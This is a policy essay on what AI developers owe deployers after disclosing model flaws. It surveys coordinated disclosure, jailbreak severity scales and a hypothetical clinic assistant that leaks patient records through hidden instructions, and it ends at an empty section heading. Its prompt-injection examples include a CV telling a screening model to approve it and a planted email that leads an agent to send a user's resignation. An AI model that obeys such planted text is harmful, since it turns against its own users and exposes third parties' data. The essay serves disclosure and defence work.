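# What AI Developers Owe Deployers After Disclosing a Serious Vulnerability

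## Developers, deployers and how flaws in AI models are disclosed

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and releases it or offers access to it. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product, service or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. When a dangerous flaw in the model comes to light, the deployer has to act, but it depends mostly on the developer to learn what is wrong, what to do in the meantime, when a fix will come, and whether the model will stay available until then. What the developer owes its deployers is a fairly new question, but software security has dealt with a similar one for some thirty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

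### The parties

Deployers often buy access to a model through a cloud reseller, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs the developer's model on its own servers. The deployer's contract may then be with the reseller, and the developer may not know that the deployer exists. A flaw can harm the deployer's users and also third parties who may never use the product, such as a patient whose file an AI assistant can open.

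The roles of developer and deployer can overlap. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that has handled software vulnerability reports for decades, gives the example of a cloud provider that both makes a product and has to install the patch. One model can also reach deployers by many routes. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common way to report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other firms' products. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, version, route and location. It can therefore take some work to find out which deployers a flaw affects.

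How a developer can fix a flaw depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it for every customer at once. However, users usually cannot tell which version they are using, and once the developer has changed the model, outsiders cannot reproduce the old problem. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", the developer has published. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anybody switch.

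### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any model behaviour or condition that allows a breach of the safety, security or use policy the system is meant to follow. A homework tutor that sometimes gives children medical advice it is supposed to refuse has a flaw, even if no one is trying to make it misbehave. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. For example, a shop's assistant has a vulnerability if it will give one customer's address to another who asks in the right way. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has happened. The shop's assistant could have its vulnerability for months without an incident, which would occur only when it gave a customer's address to someone else.

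Jailbreaks and prompt injections both get a model to do what it should not, and people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, a person words a prompt to get past the model's safeguards against harmful requests, for example by rephrasing a request for help with a poison until the model answers. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

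The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters to a deployer because the attackers differ. A jailbreaker is the person using the model. Someone who attacks by prompt injection needs no account or access, only a way to get text in front of the model, and the victim is the deployer's own user. Companies also treat the two differently. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies addressed such problems, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind.

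Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" because they thought "vulnerability" left out much of what goes wrong with AI models. The CVE programme, which gives publicly known software vulnerabilities their standard identifiers, defines a vulnerability as a problem that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by exposing secrets, tampering with data or taking a system down. A hiring model can mark down one group of applicants without an attacker or a data leak, yet the people who rely on it need to know, and its maker should have the chance to fix it. They defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the model's design.

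That definition measures a model against its own documentation, chiefly the "model card", in which a developer sets out what the model is for and where its limits lie. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another, and a developer that writes a less detailed card has fewer commitments to breach. To address this, Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to settle disputes and a rule that would bring widespread uses into scope even if the card had not foreseen them. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a breach of explicit or implicit policy. This seems to me to avoid most of the problem, because a deployer can reasonably expect an assistant not to give private records to strangers whether or not the card mentions it.

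### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, then publishing. Announcing a flaw before anyone can address it may help attackers more than defenders, but never disclosing it leaves defenders exposed to whoever finds it next. CVD is meant to keep the attackers' advantage small between the private report and publication.

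Disclosure starts when whoever found the flaw sends the vendor (the maker of the product, here the developer) enough detail to reproduce it. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, together with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, issued guidance on what should follow, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends that the vendor reply within a fixed time, such as two or three business days. The vendor then triages the report, checking that it is accurate and deciding how urgent it is. The guidance warns vendors not to assume, when they judge the risk, that customers have put the recommended protections in place.

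Disclosing a flaw usually involves an embargo, an agreed period in which those who know about the flaw keep it secret. People have long disagreed about how long it should last. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It allows less time if attackers are already using the flaw, and more if the fix requires changing something as basic as a technical standard. Others allow 90 days. Cattell and colleagues cite the Google researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. A longer embargo does not always reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and each additional person who knows about it could leak it.

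During the embargo, the vendor works on a fix. If it cannot produce one quickly, it looks for a mitigation, such as a change of settings, that lowers the risk without removing the flaw. It is good practice for the vendor to let the finder test the result and to search for other flaws of the same type. The vendor then writes an advisory for its customers. CISA recommends that the advisory cover, among other things, the affected products and versions, the root cause, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, the signs of exploitation customers can look for, and the available fixes and mitigations, all on a page that needs no login. The vendor publishes the advisory on a date it has usually agreed with the finder, and includes a CVE identifier so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

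Some vendors repair a flaw without disclosing it, a practice known as a silent fix. The objection in ordinary software is that customers are much less likely to install an update when they do not know what it is for. A fix to a hosted model reaches every deployer anyway, but a deployer that never learns of the flaw has no reason to check whether anyone had exploited it.

A coordinator is an outside body that helps when the vendor does not answer, when the vendor and finder disagree, or when many vendors share the flaw. It checks the report, passes it on, negotiates disclosure dates and may publish an advisory itself. CERT/CC does this for software and has begun to do it for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC analysts and an AI incident team now review reports of AI flaws and, where it seems warranted,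 arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators concerned. Coordinators are needed because a person who finds a weakness in one model can seldom tell which other products share it.

Software practice does not settle whether deployers should hear about a vulnerability before the public does. CERT/CC lists them among the parties "sometimes included" in coordination, and in its table of roles they receive the advisory at the same time as the public and apply the fix afterwards. In the sequence set out in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, however, affected users get time to apply mitigations before anything becomes public. Under its disclosure policy, CERT/CC also gives early notice to trusted parties who can contribute to a solution and to critical infrastructure sites that it believes to be at risk. A deployer that only wants to protect its customers might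 or might not qualify.

### Four meanings of "disclosure"

People use "disclosure" for at least four different events:

1. A report to the developer, in which a finder tells the developer about a flaw.
2. Notice to deployers, in which the developer tells them that a flaw exists and what they should do.
3. Notice to a government, in which the developer or someone else informs a regulator or a security agency.
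4. Publication, after which anyone can know, attackers included.

In the textbook order, a flaw is reported first and published last, but real cases don't always follow it. Longpre and colleagues complain that many jailbreaks appear on social media, in which case the developer, deployers and attackers may all learn of them at the same time. A government can also know of a flaw for weeks before deployers do. Developers also use "disclosure" for what they tell one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies share significant risks and their mitigations with each other. That may well make models safer, but deployers can't act on the information unless somebody passes it on to them.

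The duties discussed here begin when deployers or the public learn of the flaw, whether from the developer's notice or someone else's publication. The developer's earlier duties to whoever found the flaw are a separate subject.

### Why a model is hard to patch

CVD assumes that a fix will come. An ordinary software bug is usually a mistake at a particular place in the code, and the attack stops working once a programmer corrects it. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database can never treat what a visitor typed as a command. He argues that prompt injection has no such cure, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from the material it is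 supposed to read. He thinks there is a good chance that the problem will never be fully mitigated.

A model's behaviour is also statistical. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so, as Cattell and colleagues observe, a report of one missed email is of little use, whereas an easy recipe for getting past the filter is very useful. It is hard to draw a line between the two because a model has no distinct "exploited" state that an engineer could look for. "Fixed" tends to mean that the attack succeeds less often in testing, so someone has to decide how low the success rate must be.

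Repairing a model may mean retraining it, and because the same parameters produce all of its behaviour, training against one attack can change unrelated answers. A deployer that has tuned its product to the old version may find that the product behaves differently after the fix. A flaw that is gone from one version can also come back in a later one, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the original evidence and retest it periodically.

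David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained another AI system to attack Atlas, its web browser with an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. This uncovered a new class of prompt injections. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI shipped a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it, but still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

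OpenAI and David C agree that the flaw will not go away. OpenAI is optimistic about finding attacks early and retraining quickly, though it also advises users to limit what the agent can reach. David C mostly trusts limits outside the model, and likes the rule that a model reading a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger has. Only the developer can retrain a hosted model, but whoever built the product around it, usually the deployer, has to cut its privileges.

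### The clinic case

A hypothetical case will make the duties easier to test. A company sells an assistant that handles patients' messages for 300 clinics. The assistant runs on a hosted model that the company neither trained nor controls. It sorts 60,000 messages a day and drafts replies, and it can open patient records to do so. The model's developer then discloses a flaw that lets hidden text in a message make the assistant leak records. Nobody yet knows whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

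The company is the deployer, the clinics' staff are its users, and the patients are third parties, most of whom have probably never heard of the developer. Anyone who can write to a clinic could be the attacker. Under David C's rule, the company should never have given a system that reads outsiders' messages access to records, so it can hardly blame the developer alone. But the clinics have come to depend on the assistant, which already has that access.

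The developer knows how the flaw works and can retrain the model, filter its inputs or withdraw it, but it may not know that one of its customers has connected the model to medical files. The company knows exactly what the assistant can reach and could cut off the records within the hour, but clinic staff would then have to look things up by hand for 200 messages a day in each clinic. Whether that is worth doing depends on how easily the attack works and how soon a fix will come, and the company cannot find out either by itself. Even a very rare failure would matter at this volume, because one that happens once in 10,000 messages would happen about six times a day across all the clinics.

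## When a vulnerability is serious enough to create duties

People keep finding new flaws in every large model, and if developers had to notify all their customers of each one, deployers would soon stop reading the notices. Any duty therefore needs a threshold, which people usually express with the word "serious". But a flaw can be serious in different ways. It may make the model useful to criminals who have never heard of the deployer, or it may expose the deployer's own customers while giving criminals in general nothing new. Most proposed scales for rating jailbreaks deal with the first kind of harm.

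### Rating software vulnerabilities

The usual severity score for software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sorts the facts an analyst considers into four groups. The base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations, such as whether an attacker needs a password. The threat group covers what changes over time, chiefly whether anyone has begun to exploit the flaw. The environmental group covers one organisation's circumstances, including what the affected system does there and what protects it. The supplemental group adds context without changing the score.

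The number in an advisory is usually the base score alone, which describes "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", according to CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. Users are supposed to add the threat and environmental facts themselves. NIST, in *Vulnerability Metrics*, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and its national vulnerability database does not supply the environmental part because only the organisation concerned knows it. A flaw that scores 5 on a system that controls access to patient records may matter far more than one that scores 9 on a machine that holds no data and connects to nothing.

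CERT/CC's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is based on the idea that people with different jobs need different answers. It replaces the score with decision trees. A user answers a few questions about the flaw, and the answers lead to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled (deal with it in normal maintenance), out-of-cycle (sooner than that) or immediate.

The supplier decides whether to write a patch using the decision tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*. It covers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful the flaw is to an attacker, how much control it gives over the system, and how it could affect public safety. The deployer decides how soon to install the patch using the tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*. That tree also covers exploitation and usefulness to an attacker, but its other two questions are how exposed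 the deployer's system is and how badly people and the organisation's mission would suffer. The supplier and the deployer can therefore reach different priorities for the same flaw without either making a mistake.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, shortly after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak had taken its model Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic developed the scale with partners from Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations a more powerful model to secure their software. The stated aim was to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing the risk of a jailbreak. That aim leaves out deployers, which explains much about the scale.

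The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert must sift for errors scores lower.
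- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

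Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes a very skilled prompter to use may still give an experienced hacker new capabilities.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which raters may raise but never lower. Anthropic's reason is that the rubric may underestimate the real risk. For example, a narrow, unreliable jailbreak might still turn up a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, and that output alone could justify a response. A rater might also raise the level because no mitigation is near, or because the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something worse. The rule also prevents a developer that rates its own model from using its discretion to lower a bad result, though the developer can still score the axes low in the first place. A capability gain of 0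 matters most, because the scoring then stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell that month, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a lot and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same vulnerability, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, and the level falls to CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing. The floor does not prevent this, because it applies only within a single assessment and the later assessment starts from a new baseline.

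For the public, this seems right. Blocking one model from finding what every scanner finds would not stop any attacker, and it would hinder defenders who want to find and fix the problem. However, it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall to CJS-0 without anyone having repaired the model. If a deployer has promised its customers that its assistant will not do a certain thing, that promise is still broken after the rating falls.

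### The Frontier Model Forum's framework and the CNAS axes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It also rates cyber jailbreaks, and its four components look much like Anthropic's. Kumari's *Explained* lists them as capability gain, capability scope (how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is), ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

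*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a framework in which raters grade each component from 0 to 3. The components fall into two groups, severity and likelihood, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the result. A 0 means that the developer can handle the report through its standard practices. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 and intends to test the framework on different jailbreaks, so it is too early to rely on it.

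Some months earlier, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed four axes for judging a jailbreak's severity. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields. Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is and whether people could get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

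| | Anthropic's scale | Frontier Model Forum's framework | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks in any dangerous field |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much the technique covers | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
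| How easily people can get and use it | Discoverability; ease of weaponization | Ease of discovery; ease of deployment | Diffusion |
| Result | Levels 0 to 4; the sum is a floor | Components graded 0 to 3; capability gain sets floor and ceiling | No formula |

These differences could change a rating. Suppose a jailbreak gives attackers little added capability but is public, broad and very easy to use. Anthropic's scale adds points for the last three qualities, so the total may be high. Under the Forum's framework, the small capability gain should keep the rating lower. A deployer whose contract promised a warning "for any high-severity jailbreak" might therefore be warned under the first system but not the second.

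Depth matters most to deployers that run agents. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work. A firm that only answers one-off questions and a firm that leaves an agent running overnight would both want to know whether a jailbreak works only in single exchanges or also in longer agentic work.

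### Rating the clinic flaw

All three proposals rate a jailbreak by comparing what an attacker can do with it to what they could do without it. One possible objection is that such a scale can give a trivial rating to a flaw that leaves one deployer's customers badly exposed. The clinic assistant, which leaks patient records when a message contains hidden instructions, is a good test of this objection.

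Under CJS, the natural score for capability gain is 0, which makes the rating CJS-0, because the attacker has learned nothing about hacking and the model has not written malware or found a vulnerability in anyone's software. A more generous rater could count access to these records as a gain, since the attacker could not open them before. Even then, breadth would be low because the technique does only one thing, and discoverability would be 0 for as long as the finder kept quiet. A rater might use the discretion to go higher, since Anthropic mentions flaws with no near-term mitigation and prompt injection may never have a complete one. But none of the reasons Anthropic lists concerns whose data the model can reach. The Forum's framework, with its ceiling, would probably give the same answer. CNAS's axes come closest to capturing the problem, if "unlocks" can include access to private records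 as well as dangerous knowledge.

The first question in SSVC's deployer tree is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Nobody has evidence of that, so the answer is "none" if no working example is public. Exposure gets the highest rating because anyone can write to a clinic. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* judges a flaw's usefulness to an attacker by whether the attacker can automate the whole attack and whether the target is rich in resources. A script could send the message to all 300 clinics, and CERT/CC expects a "yes" on automation wherever a flaw allows command injection, which hidden instructions closely resemble. A store of patient records is surely a rich target, so the flaw gets the highest grade, "super effective".

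The remaining factor is human impact. The harm scale in CISA's *SSVC Calculator* covers physical, financial and psychological harm. Its most serious level requires something like several likely deaths or the destabilisation of a financial system, and psychological harm alone cannot reach it. A leak could ruin a patient's marriage or reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. These harms are grave but fall short of the top level, and the clinics could go on working.

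According to the rules for combining answers in *Enumerating Action Priority*, a flaw with no evidence of exploitation is rated "defer" or "scheduled" unless human impact is very high. So SSVC, like the jailbreak scales, does not rate the clinic flaw as an emergency on the first day, which weakens the objection.

Later events affect the two ratings differently, however. If someone starts stealing records, "defer" is no longer possible under SSVC, and the priority can rise as far as "immediate". The flaw stays at CJS-0 however many records the thief takes, because zero capability gain ends the scoring on that scale. The deployer can also change its own SSVC answers, but it cannot affect the CJS level. If it cuts the assistant off from the records, the flaw is of little use to anybody and the priority may drop to "defer", in which case the deployer might not need the developer's eventual fix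 at all.

SSVC also has a weakness here, because an answer of "none" means that nobody has evidence of exploitation, and in the clinic case nobody has looked. The developer may have logs of what the model did, and the company has the messages. Until they compare the two, the answer that most affects the priority will be based on missing information.

A jailbreak scale is a poor fit for prompt injection, but it can also miss jailbreaks that matter to deployers. Suppose that pupils find a phrase that gets a school's AI homework tutor to recommend extreme diets. Such advice is all over the web, so the pupils gain nothing from the jailbreak, and it has no connection with cyberattacks. Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's would cover it, but the school would want to know the same day. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such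 as unauthorised access, and cannot be judged from the jailbreak technique alone.

### Other ratings for prompt injection

Defenders of the jailbreak scales can argue, with some truth, that nobody meant them for prompt injection, which people rate by other means. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, launched a public tracker with a prompt injection benchmark (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, was 94.3%.

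Such figures are useful for choosing a model. If each clinic resembled one of the benchmark's scenarios, an attacker who sent 15 messages to each of the 300 clinics could expect to get through at about 7 with the best model and about 283 with the worst. Real clinics would differ from the benchmark, but the gap between the models is large enough to matter. The figures do not measure the severity of any particular flaw, though, so a developer that has just received a report of a new kind of hidden instruction cannot use them to look up how serious it is. A model with an excellent average may still fail every time against one trick.

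CVSS covers loss of confidentiality, so a deployer could use it to score an assistant that leaks patient records, as it would any other software. But the score depends on the product that uses the model. The model by itself contains no patient records, so a developer that scored only the model might in good faith find little at risk. The deployer that connected it to patient files would find much more at risk, but it can't score the flaw until the developer explains the attack.

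### Where to set the threshold

If a developer owes its deployers anything over a flaw, that duty cannot depend only on a jailbreak scale. A better test is whether someone could use the flaw to harm the deployer, or the people it serves, in a kind of use the developer offers the model for. The developer can apply this test without knowing about the clinics, because it knows whether it sells a model that can read incoming mail and open files.

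That test alone would cover too many cases, because prompt injection works on every model some of the time. A second condition is that the technique should work noticeably better than the developer had led deployers to expect. A technique that works on half of attempts would meet this condition, but a single odd failure would not. Deciding what counts as "noticeably" better still takes some judgement, and deployers have no baseline if the developer has never published a failure rate.

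A high rating on a jailbreak scale also matters to deployers because they could lose access to the model, even if the flaw never affects their customers. A critical jailbreak might pose no risk to the clinics' patients, since nobody there wants help with a cyberattack. But CNAS recommends that the government's response grow with the severity, from patching the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. A rating near the top of the scale therefore concerns a deployer even when its own SSVC answer is "defer".

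### Who should do the rating

At present, developers mostly rate the severity of reports on their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that outsiders often cannot see the rubrics, and that one developer may give its top severity rating to a finding another would barely notice. They also think developers have reasons to rate severity low, because developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record that they knew of a serious risk might help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he reported to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

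The two have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, and outside grading would bring more work to groups like it. Still, the incentive they describe is plausible, and the case for a common scale does not depend on bad faith. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to do first.

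Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first remedy is to make the developer's grading checkable. Developers would publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, and an independent expert would hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and overrides would appear in published statistics. Later, a third-party clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify all affected developers at once.

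A public rubric does not have to be complicated. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, publishes a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It gives a score out of 10 from the share of vendors affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), the share of subjects to which the technique carries over (RT) and the fidelity of the output (FD):

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

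In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. But a technique that worked perfectly on one vendor's single model, and on only one subject, would score 3.65 (a BV of 0.2, a BM of 0.1, an RT of 0 and an FD of 1). If the clinics' assistant ran on that model, the low score would not make patients any safer. Anyone can check these scores because the rubric is public, but it may still measure the wrong thing for deployers.

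Outside testers already compare models by common methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against leading models, because developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms. Gray Swan funds and keeps editorial control over its public evaluations, though it also does private work for AI developers. It built 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model then did worst on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership did not bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

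CNAS would give the job to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency would take in each report, reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models and assess it. They could compel attention in a way that a non-profit cannot, and could draw on classified knowledge of what attackers are doing. However, they would be looking for threats to the nation, so a leak from 300 clinics might not rank high. A deployer in Brazil or Kenya would also have little reason to think that the raters had considered its customers.

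An outside rater can usefully check the developer's half of the assessment: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how often the attack works, and on which versions of the model. No outside body, public or private, can fill in the deployer's half, such as what the assistant can reach. The company needs the developer's answers and not just a rating, because it could not decide from a bare "CJS-0", even from an honest rater, whether to cut off the assistant's access to the records that night.

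## Why a developer would owe its deployers anything

The clinic company needs answers that only the developer has, but needing something from somebody does not show that they owe it to you. The developer may never have heard of the company, which perhaps bought its access through a reseller, and suppose that the terms offered the model "as is". A duty in these circumstances takes some arguing for. The most natural argument goes roughly like this:

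1. The developer made the model, and so made the hazard.
2. The developer knows more about the flaw than any deployer can find out.
3. If the model is hosted, only the developer can repair it.
4. The developer invited deployers to rely on the model.
5. Someone who stands in these relations to a danger, and can reduce it at a reasonable cost, owes that much to the people in danger.

The first four premises are mostly plain facts about hosted models. Premise 5 is that facts like these create an obligation, and people disagree about that.

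The political philosopher David Miller comes closest to a general theory of premise 5. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), he asked who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right when several parties could do it. Miller calls his answer the connection theory, which Brooks sets out in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*. Responsibility depends on each party's connections to the people in need, such as whether the party caused the trouble, was at fault for it, gained from it, or is able to help. No single connection always outweighs the others. Miller thinks "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, so people have to rely on their intuitions.

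Miller had nations in mind, and applying his theory to companies is a stretch, though Brooks wants to extend it to churches and professions. The theory is attractive here because the grounds can add up. A developer that had only caused the flaw, or only knew about it, might owe little, while one with all four connections might owe a good deal. But people who weigh the connections differently cannot settle their disagreement by calculation.

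Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, also objects that the theory can let a party that caused the suffering avoid remedying it. With AI models, the whole burden might fall on a large cloud reseller because it was best placed to act. That could be sensible right after the disclosure but quite unfair a month later, when somebody has to pay for the damage.

### Making the hazard

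The flaw exists because the developer trained and released the model. A developer can answer that it did nothing wrong. Nobody knows how to build a model that resists every attack, and in the clinic case an attacker would do the harm, using access to records that the company set up. The law gives this defence some support. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took.

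But a person can be responsible for something without being at fault. A careful driver who hits a dog that ran into the road has done nothing wrong, yet ought to stop and look for the owner, and has more reason to do so than a bystander. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (2014) explains such cases by arguing that it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. He adds that several parties can own a risk together. That fits the clinic case, where the developer released a model that it knew attackers could manipulate and the company then connected the model to patient files. So premise 1 gives the developer a share of the responsibility, but by itself it does not establish how large that share is or that the developer must do more than the company.

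### Knowing more than deployers can find out

Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which nobody sees the whole. Developers know their models' limitations and usual ways of failing, but not what customers will do with them. The firms that adapt a model to a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically able, although harm tends to happen in the settings they adapt it for. The business that finally uses the result understands its own work best and may know nothing about failures that others found further up the chain. (Both the adapting firm and the final business count as deployers here.)

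They give three reasons why knowledge of a risk doesn't get passed down the chain. Sometimes a company keeps the risk to itself for commercial reasons, and can fix this by disclosing it. Sometimes it does not know that it has created a risk, so it has nothing to disclose, though it may have a duty to look. And sometimes the risk appears only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so a one-way notice is not enough and the two have to compare what they know. The clinic leak is partly of this last kind, because the hidden text does little harm until the assistant can open records.

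The obvious objection to premise 2 is that knowing about a danger does not usually make someone responsible for dealing with it. A security researcher who hears of the flaw has no obligation to call 300 clinics. The developer also has a decent reason to say little, since the details might leak.

A voluntary risk-management standard for makers of large AI models gives a partial answer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that an organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. An organisation that could develop the capability should take the task on too. The Oslo researcher has information but can do almost nothing with it, whereas the developer can reproduce the attack and measure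 how often it works. The profile accepts that developers may leave the details of vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors and similar bodies can see them. That is a reason to choose carefully whom to tell, but it doesn't justify telling nobody.

The standard's recommendation that responsibility follow information and capability still needs a justification. A good one starts from a claim by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, that a party can be coherently held accountable for a risk only if it knows about the risk and controls it at the same time. In the clinic case, the developer knows about the flaw and the company controls what the assistant can reach, so nobody has both knowledge and control. If everyone stays silent, patients may suffer a harm for which nobody can fairly be held accountable. Once the developer explains the flaw,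 the company has both, and patients can hold it accountable. By the same principle, the company should search the assistant's messages for attacks, because it has access to them.

### Being the only one who can fix it

The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argued that our duties reach well beyond the people to whom we have made promises or signed contracts, because many more people are vulnerable to what we do. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on the book, he thought we acquire all special responsibilities in the same way, to the extent that others depend on our choices and actions. *The Stranger Ethic*, on the same blog, recounts a case Goodin discusses. A badly injured man tells a stranger, the only other person nearby, to call an ambulance. She has to do it, and nobody would first ask whether she had agreed to be responsible for him.

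Deployers of a hosted model depend on the developer in a similar way, because nobody else can retrain it. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, which others can retrain. But calling an ambulance takes a minute, while retraining a model is expensive and may disrupt other customers' products. Unlike a man bleeding in the road, the clinic company also chose to depend on one model, profited from doing so, and can cut off access to the records within the hour.

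In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams considers when companies should step in to remedy injustice and finds it too simplistic to pick out the responsible party by capacity alone. A rich rival developer might be able to give the clinics a safer model for free, but hardly anyone thinks it must.

Goodin's principle can accommodate much of this because the duty it describes comes in degrees. The clinics depend far less on the rival than on the developer, because the rival could offer a replacement but could not repair this model. Where a deployer can protect itself, as the company can by cutting off access to the records, it depends less on the developer and the developer owes it less. The developer still has a strong duty to do what only it can do when that takes little effort, and a weaker duty when it takes a lot. A developer with no fix in sight would still owe a warning, much as a stranger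 who knows no first aid should still call for help.

### Inviting deployers to rely on the model

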